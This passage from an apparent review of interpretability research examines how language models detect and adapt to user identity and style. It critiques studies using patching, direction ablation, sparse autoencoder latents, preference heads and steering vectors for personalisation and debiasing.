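The effect has to start at the persona word and end at the last position, as in Nanda's example with the two names, so part of this account was bound to be true. The more informative result is that later layers seem to get most of their information about the persona from the first MLP's output rather than from the word's embedding. This is only weak evidence that the MLP represents what the persona means, because the same could be true of any word.

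The study's claim about bias is also too strong. Patching in activations from the neutral prompt improved the model's answers when it was answering as an Asian or White student. Poonia and Jain take this as a sign that the patched components introduce bias, but they had selected questions that the model answered correctly with the neutral prompt. On the 227 questions that it got right only as an Asian student, we would expect the same patch to make its answers worse.

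The researchers studied three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and patched individual heads only in the smallest. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer and the MLP in layer 18 also had large effects, which the researchers don't explain. The main limitation is that the personas were assigned to the model rather than the user, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models represent users.

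### Conversations that imply who the user is

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied users who never state their race, gender or age. They started with 50 scenarios and had GPT-4o write several versions of a five-turn conversation for each. In the cued versions, every user turn contains one cue, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, and all the cues in a conversation point to the same identity. In the neutral version, neutral phrases replace the cues, and the topics of the assistant's turns stay the same. Every conversation ends with the same request for five films.

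There were nine sets of cues: Black, Asian and White; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. The researchers ran the conversations through Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, and compared the recommendations in two ways:

- Semantic distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the plot summaries of the films recommended after the cued and neutral conversations. It measures how much the recommendations change, but not in what direction.
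- The tagged share is the fraction of the five films that GPT-4o associates with the identity, minus the same fraction after the neutral conversation.

One of the researchers also labelled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 93 per cent of films for race, 83 per cent for gender and 63 per cent for age, so the results on age are the least reliable.

Black and child cues changed the recommendations in all five models, and White cues changed them in none. Adult cues had no significant effect in three models. The number of cue sets with a significant effect ranged from four in Qwen3-8B to seven in Llama, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. A model could detect the White cues and still show no change, because its usual recommendations may already be those it would give a user it classified as White.

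### Choosing layers by patching

Yan and colleagues used denoising to find the layers that carry the effect, with a cued run, a neutral run and a patched run for each layer. For each patch, they copied the last token's residual stream after that layer's attention step from the cued run into the neutral run.

Patching only the last token avoids the problem of conversations with different lengths. As a readout, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the models' probabilities for the first token of the response:

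score = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued).

If the neutral and cued runs diverge by 0.20, and the patched run diverges from the cued run by 0.05, the score is 0.75. In practice, the researchers added a small constant to the denominator and restricted scores to between 0 and 1. They discarded the 40 per cent of conversations with the smallest original divergence, then kept the ten layers with the highest average scores for each model and set of cues.

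This procedure is a poor way to find where personalisation begins. When the last layer is patched, the run must match the cued run, because the final residual stream at the last token determines the next token. Other late layers tend to score highly for the same reason. A high score in an early layer would be much more informative. Ten layers are also nearly a third of Llama-3-8B, so the result doesn't narrow down the location much.

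### A signal that tracks the recommendations

Yan and colleagues next tested whether a larger change in activations goes with a larger change in recommendations. For each conversation they calculated

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖,

where A is the last-token activation and the bars denote a vector's length. They averaged s over the ten selected layers, then measured its correlation with each measure of the recommendations across the 50 scenarios. The table gives the range across the five models for three sets of cues.

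| Cues | Correlation with semantic distance | Correlation with tagged share |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| White | At most 0.34 | 0.18 in one model, too little change in the others |

The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues and semantic distance in Llama. Across all 45 combinations of model and cues, the correlation tended to be stronger where the recommendations changed more. In Llama, the pattern also held on average for books and articles, though for female cues the correlation with the tagged share was near zero in both.

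If many of the selected layers are late, we would expect a correlation whatever caused the change, because a large change in late-layer activations should usually go with a large change in the output. We would also expect a weak correlation where the recommendations barely changed, because there was little variation for the signal to correlate with.

The researchers chose the layers and measured the correlations on the same 50 scenarios. They name this reuse as a concern but report no test on held-out scenarios. The reuse may not have inflated the correlations much, because they chose layers by patching score rather than by correlation. They could easily have checked this by choosing layers on half of the scenarios and testing them on the other half.

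### Combining two cues

Real conversations can reveal several things about a user at once. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote four-turn conversations with two cues to each of two attributes, such as race and age. For comparison, they wrote versions that kept only one pair of cues. In the three models they analysed, the semantic distance with all four cues was 28 to 38 per cent below the sum of the distances with each pair alone.

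They call this effect sub-additive, but their measure may account for part of the shortfall. Almost any change to a conversation can alter the recommendations a little, and adding two distances counts that small change twice. Suppose rewording alone produces a distance of 0.06 and each pair of cues adds 0.04. Each pair then gives a distance of 0.10, for a sum of 0.20, while both pairs together give 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.14. This is 30 per cent below the sum, even though the effects of the cues add up exactly.

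The tagged share gives some support to this explanation. For the first attribute in each pair, the researchers calculated

share with both − share with the first cues − share with the second cues + share with neither,

which is zero if the effects add up. The average was −0.0007, and none of the 90 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The combination did have particular effects in some models. In Llama, for instance, films associated with a gender became much less common when the cues suggested a Black woman. But only 12 of 405 tests for such effects were significant, and none was in Mistral or Qwen3-8B.

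Inside the models, the change in activation with both pairs of cues was roughly a weighted sum of the changes with each pair alone. In Llama, the average weights were 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender; exact addition would give 1 for both. Across the models, the weighted sum left a remainder 30 to 42 per cent as long as the vector for the combined change.

### Removing one cue's direction

To test whether the activation difference causes the change in recommendations, Yan and colleagues used direction ablation. They averaged the differences for one attribute and removed the part that overlapped with the other attribute's direction. They then subtracted the activation's projection onto the resulting direction, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 5. They did this in two to six layers per attribute in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. The three models, three pairs of attributes and two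 possible targets per pair gave 18 settings.

The share of films tagged with the targeted attribute fell significantly in 7 of the 18 settings, and in 3 of those the other attribute's share barely changed. In the clearest case, removing the gender direction in Mistral lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169, while the share of race-associated films changed by only 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.130 and that of age-associated films by 0.104.

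These counts are optimistic because the researchers report each setting at the strength that most lowered the targeted share on the test conversations. At a strength of 1, which removes the projection exactly, the share fell significantly in only 3 of the 18 settings. A strength of 5 reverses the projection and enlarges it, turning 2 into −8.

The researchers also tested the directions on the same scenarios they had taken them from. Each two-cue conversation contained the same cues as the single-attribute versions used to derive the directions. Averaging over many conversations limits how much any one of them can shape a direction, but the study does not show that the directions would work on new cues.

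The main control was a random direction. Its first version was too weak because it did not match the amount that the real edit removed from each activation. A stricter version matched that amount. In this comparison, at a strength of 1, the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered race-associated films by 0.060 when the conversation also contained age cues, while the random direction raised them by 0.009. At a strength of 5, random directions also changed the plots of the recommended films, so the changes in semantic distance at that strength partly reflect general disruption.

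The other comparison was with an instruction to ignore demographics. By semantic distance, ablation in Qwen3-8B had up to 9.2 times as much effect as the instruction, and in Mistral the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations in the wrong direction. But in Llama, the instruction lowered the tagged share by 0.054 to 0.076 in four settings where ablation did not lower it.

Ablation had little effect on general performance. On 500 MMLU questions, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at a strength of 1 and 2.8 points at a strength of 5. MMLU accuracy doesn't show whether the recommendations stayed good. At a strength of 1, 76 to 89 per cent of them overlapped with the original ones, but at a strength of 5 only 39 to 59 per cent did.

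In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) remove the entire shift caused by a user's history instead of a single direction. If h(x, u) is the activation for question x with the history of user u, and h(x) is the activation without it, the shift is h(x, u) − h(x). Subtracting it leaves h(x), so this is the same as patching in an activation from a run without the history. They make this edit only when a probe predicts that the history will distort a factual answer. They pick the layer by comparing how well each layer predicts the right answer with and without the history. This finds where the history's effect is easiest to see, which may not be where an intervention has the most effect.

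### The topic of a cue and the identity of the user

Suppose a user mentions a Kwanzaa celebration and the model then recommends *Black Panther*. The model may have inferred that the user is Black and recommended a film it associates with Black viewers. Or it may have continued the topic of the conversation, as it would for anyone who mentioned Kwanzaa. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

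The neutral conversations can't show whether the model is responding to the cue's topic or to its evidence about the user, because replacing the cue removes both. Either explanation predicts a difference in activation, a larger share of associated films and a correlation between the two. Either also predicts that ablating the average difference should weaken the effect. The problem may be worse in real conversations, since the researchers cite evidence that topic can dominate such effects there.

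Some of their results suggest that topic matters. When they tried to rebuild a two-cue activation difference from its single-cue parts, the average fit was 0.646, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.095 when the parts came from a different conversation with cues to the same identities. If the differences mainly represented an inferred identity, this second fit should have been much higher. Most of each difference therefore seems to reflect its particular cues, though this could include their wording as well as their topic.

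The researchers also calculated directions from conversations in which the user stated the attribute, which should contain less of the implicit cues' topics. In eight of nine comparisons, removing a stated-attribute direction changed the recommendations less, by semantic distance, than removing the direction from implicit cues. However, in one setting, removing the stated-attribute direction reduced age-associated films in Qwen3-8B's recommendations by 0.155, while removing the other direction did not reduce them. An inferred identity may therefore play some part in the recommendations.

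A better test would vary the topic and the user's identity separately. The user could write "I'm cooking for our family's Kwanzaa" in one conversation and "I'm writing an article about Kwanzaa" in another. The topic would be the same, but only the first sentence is strong evidence of the user's identity. Researchers could also use cues that reveal little about the topic, such as dialect or spelling. If patching between such conversations changed the recommendations, an inferred identity would be a much more convincing explanation.

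### Removing bias while keeping recognition

Even if a model represents a user's identity, removing the whole representation may be undesirable because some tasks need it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether feature ablation can reduce stereotypes without making a model worse at recognising demographic groups. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or occupations and told it to write a label after each. They counted linking the name "Ming" to "Asian" as recognition, and linking an occupation to a race as a stereotype.

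They selected 100 sparse autoencoder latents per layer, either by attribution to the label's probability or by correlation with a particular group. They also tried the latents that both methods selected, and those that only attribution selected. They then set the chosen latents to zero. For names, they measured accuracy. For occupations, they measured the KL divergence between the labels and an even split across races. The table gives the main results for race.

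| Task used to choose latents | Selection method | Accuracy on names | Divergence for occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Names | Both methods | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Occupations | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Occupations | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Ablating latents chosen by attribution on names reduced the divergence for occupations by 34 per cent and lowered accuracy by only two points. This is fairly good evidence that the model can recognise a group without relying on everything that produces the stereotype. The test is also stricter than ablating latents on the task used to select them. Choosing latents by correlation worked much worse. Ablating those chosen on occupations lowered accuracy on names by almost 14 points and slightly increased the divergence.

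For gender, the best result came from removing latents chosen by attribution on names, which cut the divergence by only 6 per cent and slightly raised accuracy. For education, the ranking of the methods reversed. Shan and Mueller compared the model's answers with the actual education levels of American workers in each occupation. Removing latents chosen by correlation reduced the divergence by 31 per cent, but removing those chosen by attribution increased it by 75 per cent. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for too many occupations, which they call prior collapse.

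That failure suggests that attribution can select latents the model needs to tell occupations apart. Many of the top latents responded to formal or technical language rather than demographic words. Ablating latents chosen by attribution raised the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how unlikely they are under another model, by an average of 30 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for latents chosen by correlation. The increase was 3.4 per cent for the race latents chosen using names, so damage to the output probably doesn't explain the best result.

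The study's comparison lacks a matched random control, though, and a disrupted model could also produce an even split across races by assigning labels at random. The effect also depends on the format. When the model had to write the label before each name or occupation, removing latents chosen by attribution did little to reduce bias.

The prompts contain only lists of words to label, with no user. A closer test of personalisation would ablate the same latents when a user who signs as Ming asks for career advice, then compare the advice with what the model gives the same user under another name.

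## Locating personalisation with real users' writing

Ablation doesn't need matched prompts, so researchers can use it to study real users, with something the user wrote as the known answer. For example, a researcher can give a model a journalist's past articles and headlines, then a new article, and measure the probability the model assigns to the new article's published headline. If removing an attention head lowers that probability, the head may carry information about the journalist.

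### The LaMP benchmark

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from texts of this kind. Each example has an input, a profile of the user's other inputs and outputs, and a reference, which is the user's own output for that input. The tasks cover headlines for Huffington Post articles, titles for scientific papers, email subject lines, tweets, citations, film tags and product ratings.

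The texts are natural because people wrote them for their own readers, and nobody designed them to reveal an attribute. The requests are less natural. A fixed template turns each article into a request for a headline, which the journalist never made to a chatbot. For the tweet task, ChatGPT paraphrased each tweet, and the model has to turn the paraphrase back into the user's own wording.

Each text may also reflect the writing of people other than the user. When an article has several authors, Salemi and colleagues credit it to the first. Editors often write newspaper headlines, and a co-author may have chosen a paper's title. In one version of the benchmark, the profile can include texts that the user wrote after the reference, while the other version uses only earlier texts.

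Profiles are long (287 articles per journalist on average in the first version), so the model gets only a few items at a time. The table shows a small fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 scores on that version with one profile item or none. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with the reference.

| Task | No item | Random item, any user | Random item, same user | Most relevant item, same user |
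|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.173 |
| Paper titles | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.440 |
| Email subjects | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| Tweets | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.524 |

A relevant item from the user's own profile helped on all four tasks, but not all of the improvement came from personalisation. A random email from any user gave 45 per cent of the gain from the user's own most relevant email, presumably because any example shows the model what a subject line looks like. For paper titles, a random paper by the same author helped no more than a random paper by any author.

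### How much of the benefit depends on the user

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, found that relevant items from other people's profiles improved performance on two of six LaMP tasks and worsened it on the other four, while relevant items from the user's own profile helped on nearly all of them. The benefit came from the user's past outputs. In headline generation, past headlines alone worked about as well as past headlines with their articles, so a search for the responsible components could start with those that process the headlines.

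A more recent study found much less personalisation to locate. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress a user's history into eight vectors, which they fed to an unmodified 3-billion-parameter model. On headlines, the model scored 0.192 with the user's own history, 0.189 with none and 0.186 with a random user's. On paper titles, the corresponding scores were 0.501, 0.497 and 0.501. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

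The history mattered more on an older LaMP task, sorting news articles into categories. Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. When the histories contained only the categories of past articles, the same swap still lowered it by 8.7 points. Replacing the user's history with other people's articles that had matching categories and similar text lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Most of the effect of the random swap therefore seems to come from the topics a user writes about.

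These results show that before looking for the heads that use a user's profile, a researcher should compare that profile with a similar user's. A profile in the prompt may still have a personal effect, because compressing the history may have lost some of the user's style.

### Scoring heads by their effect on the user's text

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, searched for heads that carry a user's preferences in style and topic. They first ran the model on an input x with the profile u, and calculated its average loss on the text y that the user wrote:

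L(x, u, y) = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, u, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens in y. They then masked one head h, calculated the loss again, and averaged the increase over many examples. They call the result the Preference Contribution Score:

PCS(h) = average of [L without h − L with h].

After repeating this for every head, they kept the K heads with the highest scores and called them preference heads. Because users differ, they also grouped users whose past texts were similar and repeated the search within each group.

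To strengthen personalisation, they run the model twice for each new token, once intact and once with the preference heads masked, and combine the two sets of logits:

new logits = (1 + γ) × logits with the heads − γ × logits without them.

This adds γ times the heads' effect to the ordinary logits. Suppose the intact model gives "Criticises" a logit of 3.2 and "Slams" a logit of 3.0, and masking the heads lowers these to 3.1 and 2.0. With γ = 1, the new logits are 3.3 for "Criticises" and 4.0 for "Slams", so the word that depends more on the heads now has the higher logit. Zhang and colleagues call this method Differential Preference Steering.

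### Gains on headlines and losses on titles

They compared it with three methods that also amplify a difference between two sets of logits. One masks retrieval heads instead of preference heads, another weakens the context, and the third contrasts different layers. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

| Task | Model | Preference heads | Retrieval heads | Context | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
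| Headlines | Llama-3-8B | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.169 |
| Headlines | Qwen2-7B | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.164 |
| Headlines | Mistral-7B | 0.154 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Paper titles | Llama-3-8B | 0.324 | 0.401 | 0.353 | 0.364 |
| Paper titles | Qwen2-7B | 0.407 | 0.431 | 0.420 | 0.428 |
| Paper titles | Mistral-7B | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.438 | 0.436 |
| Tweets | Llama-3-8B | 0.339 | 0.323 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
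| Tweets | Qwen2-7B | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Tweets | Mistral-7B | 0.344 | 0.341 | 0.334 | 0.329 |

Amplifying preference heads gave the best headline score in two of the three models, though by only 0.002 in Llama. On paper titles it came last in every model, on ROUGE-1 and the study's two other measures. The comparison with retrieval heads is the most informative, because the two methods differ mainly in which heads they mask. In all three models, preference heads worked better for headlines and retrieval heads worked better for titles. Zhang and colleagues describe their gains as consistent across models and tasks, but the results for titles contradict this.

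The other tasks gave mixed results too. On film tags, Qwen2 was 39.0 per cent accurate with preference heads and at most 24.1 per cent accurate with the rival methods. On product ratings, the method had the lowest error according to the study's text, but in both models tested at least one rival had a lower one.

The results tables leave out ordinary decoding with the profile in the prompt (equivalent to γ = 0). An ordinary baseline appears only in the compute estimates. Without this comparison, the large gain on film tags could mean either that the preference heads helped Qwen2 or that the rival methods made it worse.

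Human annotators also compared 100 pairs of headlines, each with one headline from this method and one from the method that weakens the context. They judged this method's headline a better match for the user's profile in 40 per cent of cases and the other method's in 34 per cent. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preference heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads. They report that this consistently lowered performance, but give no scores. Their figure for this control shows only that the preference heads form a sparser pattern across the model than the random ones.

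### Subtracting the effect a head has without a profile

Even a convincing random control would show only that the chosen heads matter, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the user. The Preference Contribution Score measures how much the model depends on a head when the profile is present, but doesn't subtract how much it depends on the same head without one. A head that identifies the main subject of an article could rank high because it would help with any journalist's headline. This criticism comes from analysing the formula, not from the study's findings, and the losses in the example below are invented.

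| | Loss with the profile | Loss without the profile | Benefit of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Head A masked | 2.30 | 2.48 | 0.18 |
| Head B masked | 2.10 | 2.21 | 0.11 |

Masking head A raises the loss by 0.30 with the profile, so its Preference Contribution Score is 0.30. But masking it also raises the loss by 0.28 without the profile. Head B scores only 0.10, but has almost no effect without the profile (0.01). The correction is a difference of differences:

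corrected score = (L without h − L with h, profile given) − (L without h − L with h, no profile).

This gives 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 for head A and 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 for head B, so head B now ranks above head A. The corrected score is also how much masking the head reduces the benefit of the profile. Masking head A removes a tenth of that benefit, and masking head B removes nearly half.

An even better comparison would use a similar user's profile instead of no profile. Any journalist's profile shows the model what a headline looks like and makes the prompt longer, so a head that responds to the format or the length could still get a high corrected score. Comparing two similar profiles would remove most of these effects.

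Steering could also produce better headlines by amplifying generally useful heads, so the improvement doesn't establish that the heads are specific to personalisation. Some of the study's results fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 rated the headlines from 1 to 5, the method's average advantage over the method that weakens the context was 0.48 for relevance to the article, but only 0.30 for alignment with the user's preferences and 0.29 for style.

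### Individual differences or noise

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the score for individual users and compared the users' top K heads. For most pairs of users, the two lists had almost no heads in common (a Jaccard index near zero). They conclude that different users depend on different heads.

Noisy scores would produce the same pattern. Even if all users depended on the same heads, a researcher with only a few texts from each user would get scores with large random errors. A list of the top 20 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads could then consist mostly of heads whose errors happened to be large and positive, in which case two users' lists would rarely share a head.

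The near-zero overlap between journalists' top-ranked heads may be due to noise. Everyone in the headline task is doing the same job, and the score doesn't subtract a head's general usefulness, so we would expect some heads to rank high for every journalist, even if others matter only for particular journalists. Averaging over many users would reduce the noise, but could leave generally useful heads at the top.

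Splitting each user's data would help to distinguish individuality from noise. This test, like the corrected score, is a proposal and not something the study did:

1. Divide each user's texts at random into two halves.
2. Calculate the scores and choose the top 20 heads separately for each half.
3. Compare the two lists from the same user.
4. Compare lists from different users, again using one half of each user's texts.

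If two lists from the same user share 12 heads (a Jaccard index of 12/28, or 0.43) and lists from different users share only 2 (2/38, or 0.05), the low overlap between users probably reflects a real difference. If the same user's lists also share only 2 heads, the scores are too noisy to show whether users differ.

A high overlap within a user could still come from topic, since both halves of a sports reporter's writing are about sport. The researcher should therefore also compare users who write about the same subjects.

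The study's stability test compares lists of different lengths. If both lists come from the same scores, the top 20 heads always include the top 10, so their Jaccard index is 0.5 even if the scores are pure noise.

Other work suggests that the noise could be large. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated an automatic search for circuits on random resamples of the same data. The resulting circuits differed in structure and reproduced the model's behaviour less faithfully.

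Romanova and colleagues tested for individual differences on the news-category task, where they had about five test items per user. The tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for 51 per cent of the total. The effects were almost as concentrated when they redrew everyone's results from one common pool, which removes any real differences between users (a Gini coefficient of 0.758, compared with 0.761 in the real data), so the concentration doesn't show that the history matters mainly to a small minority. The effects varied slightly more between real users than in the redrawn data, so there may be some individual differences, but five items per user are too few to identify them.

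### Style vectors from sparse autoencoder features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, used a sparse autoencoder instead of attention heads. They ran Llama-3-8B on a user's past texts, encoded the activation at each token of the user's outputs as a list of latents, and averaged the lists. They decoded the average z̄ into a style vector and added it to the residual stream while the model wrote:

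v = z̄W_dec + b_dec,  h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. They also added a second vector for each group of similar requests. To calculate it, they took the model's average activation on the user's own text and subtracted its average activation on text it had written after seeing other users' examples.

With both vectors, the model's ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.155 to 0.187 on headlines and from 0.443 to 0.488 on paper titles. The best rival methods scored 0.178 and 0.462. In the same tests, putting relevant past texts in the prompt lowered the scores to 0.126 and 0.227. A profile in the prompt can therefore make a model worse, so the missing comparison with ordinary decoding matters for preference heads.

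The evidence for these style vectors comes from steering and benchmark gains. The study's ablation section removes parts of the method rather than latents from the model. For example, leaving out the autoencoder vector lowered the headline score to 0.162. To find the latents that the model normally uses to adapt to a user, researchers would have to ablate particular latents while the model reads a profile, and check whether this reduces the profile's benefit more than ablating other, equally active latents does.

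Chen and colleagues argue that the autoencoder separates style from content, but their formula selects no style latents. Every latent enters the average. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the average latents gives the same result as averaging the reconstructed activations:

v = average of x̂ = average of x − average of e.

The vector is therefore just the user's average activation (x) without the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct (e). Leaving it out may still help, since the autoencoder version scored 0.462 in a separate comparison on paper titles, while averaging the activations directly scored 0.440.

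Some of the gain probably has little to do with the individual user. A vector built from a single past text raised the headline score to 0.180, achieving 78 per cent of the gain from five texts. In one example, the ordinary model wrote a long sentence about Facebook and Instagram removing posts, and the steered model shortened it to "Facebook and Instagram began removing posts about abortion", which any headline writer would prefer. The study doesn't report a control that steers with another journalist's vector, which would show how much of the improvement is personal.

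### Whether higher scores mean a closer style

Both studies judge success by word overlap and by ratings from a language model, and neither reliably measures a person's style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) asked Qwen 3 32B to write posts in the style of 50 real bloggers and measured similarity with a separate model trained to recognise authors. Real posts had an average similarity of 0.756 when they were by the same blogger and 0.626 when they were by different bloggers. The personalised posts scored only 0.494 to 0.508 against the blogger they were meant to imitate, barely above the 0.484 for posts written without personalisation.

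The low scores may partly reflect general signs of machine writing. Personalisation did change the text, because the recognition model could usually match generated posts meant for the same blogger. But the low scores conflict with ratings from a language model, in which posts from one method showed 54 per cent of the target blogger's traits and the blogger's own posts showed 43 per cent. Sawant tested only prompting methods, so steering may do better. Still, the ratings in the two steering studies are weak evidence that the models wrote more like particular users.

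## Whether findings from constructed users hold in realistic settings

Suppose a researcher uses invented conversations to find a direction that represents the user's gender, and removing it makes a model's film recommendations less stereotyped. This matters to real users only if the same edit works on real conversations and the model adapts to gender there by a similar amount. Either condition can hold without the other, because the edit may remove a gender signal that had almost no effect in real conversations, or gender may have a large effect there through components that the invented conversations never engaged.

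The best evidence on whether edits transfer to realistic settings comes from hiring and admissions, where the model judges an applicant. Recorded conversations with chatbots provide the best evidence on the size of the behaviour.

### Synthetic directions on real résumés

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) took race and gender directions from synthetic scenarios and tested them on real résumés. A language model wrote the scenarios, each a paragraph about a decision on hiring, credit or a similar matter. A name, a pronoun or an explicit statement signalled the person's race or gender. In each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged each group's activations over all tokens and took the difference between the averages. They then divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1.

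They used these directions on résumés from the information technology sector, changing only the candidate's name. They moved the activation's projection to the midpoint between the two groups at every token and layer, using the affine edit described earlier. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with the same résumés.

With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the four open models tested had gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. When the prompt also included a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Across all models and settings, including commercial models, gaps reached 12 points, always favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. In the open models, the edit brought every gap below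 2.5 points, and most below 1.

More realistic prompts made the bias larger. A researcher who patched between two plain prompts would have found almost no bias. The synthetic directions could still work because they came from the difference between groups of people, not from biased decisions.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some candidates had attended Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others had attended Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and the edit reduced this bias too. The directions came from a separate dataset that signalled race in other ways, so this is fairly good evidence that the models treated the colleges as signs of race. But a college can also signal prestige or region. Editing random directions by the same amount would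 show whether the reduction was specific to race.

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In preliminary tests, setting the projection to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is the strongest result in favour of transfer, but it supports a limited claim. The edit covers every layer and position, so it tests whether a direction keeps its meaning in new prompts, not whether a particular layer or head found on synthetic prompts also matters in realistic ones. The prompts also concern candidates described in a document, whom a model may represent differently from the user it is talking to. Even the realistic prompts generally lacked a job description.

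### Race subspaces in new formats

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) came closer to testing localisation because they changed one token's activation in one layer. They wrote short profiles of university applicants in which only the name suggested whether the person was Asian, Black, Latino or White. They then asked Gemma 2B whether to admit each applicant, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers.

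They looked for a subspace that carried race by patching part of an activation from one applicant's run into another's:

h′ = (I − P)h(target) + P h(source),

where P projects an activation onto the subspace. They trained P so that patching had the same effect on the answer as swapping the applicants' names. The best subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. At the last token in layer 10, patching it produced the predicted answer 85 per cent of the time.

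To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's activation in the subspace with the average over races. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions for the four races on the same profile, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. The score can range from 0 to 50, and the edit lowered it from 13.5 to 5.8.

They then took a subspace learned from admissions and applied it in three new settings, this time in layer 11. The table also shows the results of removing a random subspace.

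| New setting | Original bias | Bias after averaging race | Change in acceptance rate | Bias after removing a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 points | 3.95 |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 points | 6.52 |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 points | 23.03 |

The bias score for the bulleted list fell because the model rejected almost everybody. For profiles that stated the applicant's race, replacing the whole activation with an average did about as well (5.05), so finding a race subspace brought little benefit. Only hiring looks like a success, and even there, removing a random subspace achieved 72 per cent of the reduction. That control is imperfect, because removing a subspace is a different operation from averaging within it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

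The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one edit transferred and the other mostly did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, many scenarios and one direction per attribute in each layer. Nguyen and Tan trained a much larger subspace on a single format, and it was large enough to fit details of that format. They also edited only one layer, so information about race could still reach the answer by other routes. Broad edits plausibly transfer better for this reason, but they reveal less about where the model uses the information.

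Steering may also have a different effect late in a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a 2026 study, tested a direction that made a model more likely to answer "Yes" to factual questions in simple prompts. On questions about chakras, steering along this direction had opposite effects in an empty prompt and after a full conversation about chakras. A direction that reduces stereotypes after five constructed turns could therefore have a different effect after fifty turns with a real user.

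### Recognising constructed and real users

The most accurate recognition of user attributes comes from synthetic conversations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes on the activations of the chat version of Llama-2-13B. The best probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on conversations left out of training.

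The researchers trained a second set of probes for steering. They tested 30 questions per attribute, and adding these probes' weight vectors to ten layers changed the model's answers as expected for 93 to 100 per cent of them. GPT-4 judged success by matching two answers to two contrasting groups, so guessing would give about 50 per cent. One surprising effect was that steering the model towards a user of low socioeconomic status changed its answer from suggesting direct flights to Hawaii to stating that there were none.

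Chen and colleagues also tested their system on 19 real people, who asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes' average accuracy on age, gender and education was 78 per cent. But every participant had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have given an average accuracy of at least 82 per cent. The test therefore provides no evidence that the probes could tell real users apart.

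A much larger test gave poor results. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of real people's conversations with language models. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and the English part of the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 by 1,220 participants in India and the United States. The participants reported their own demographic details.

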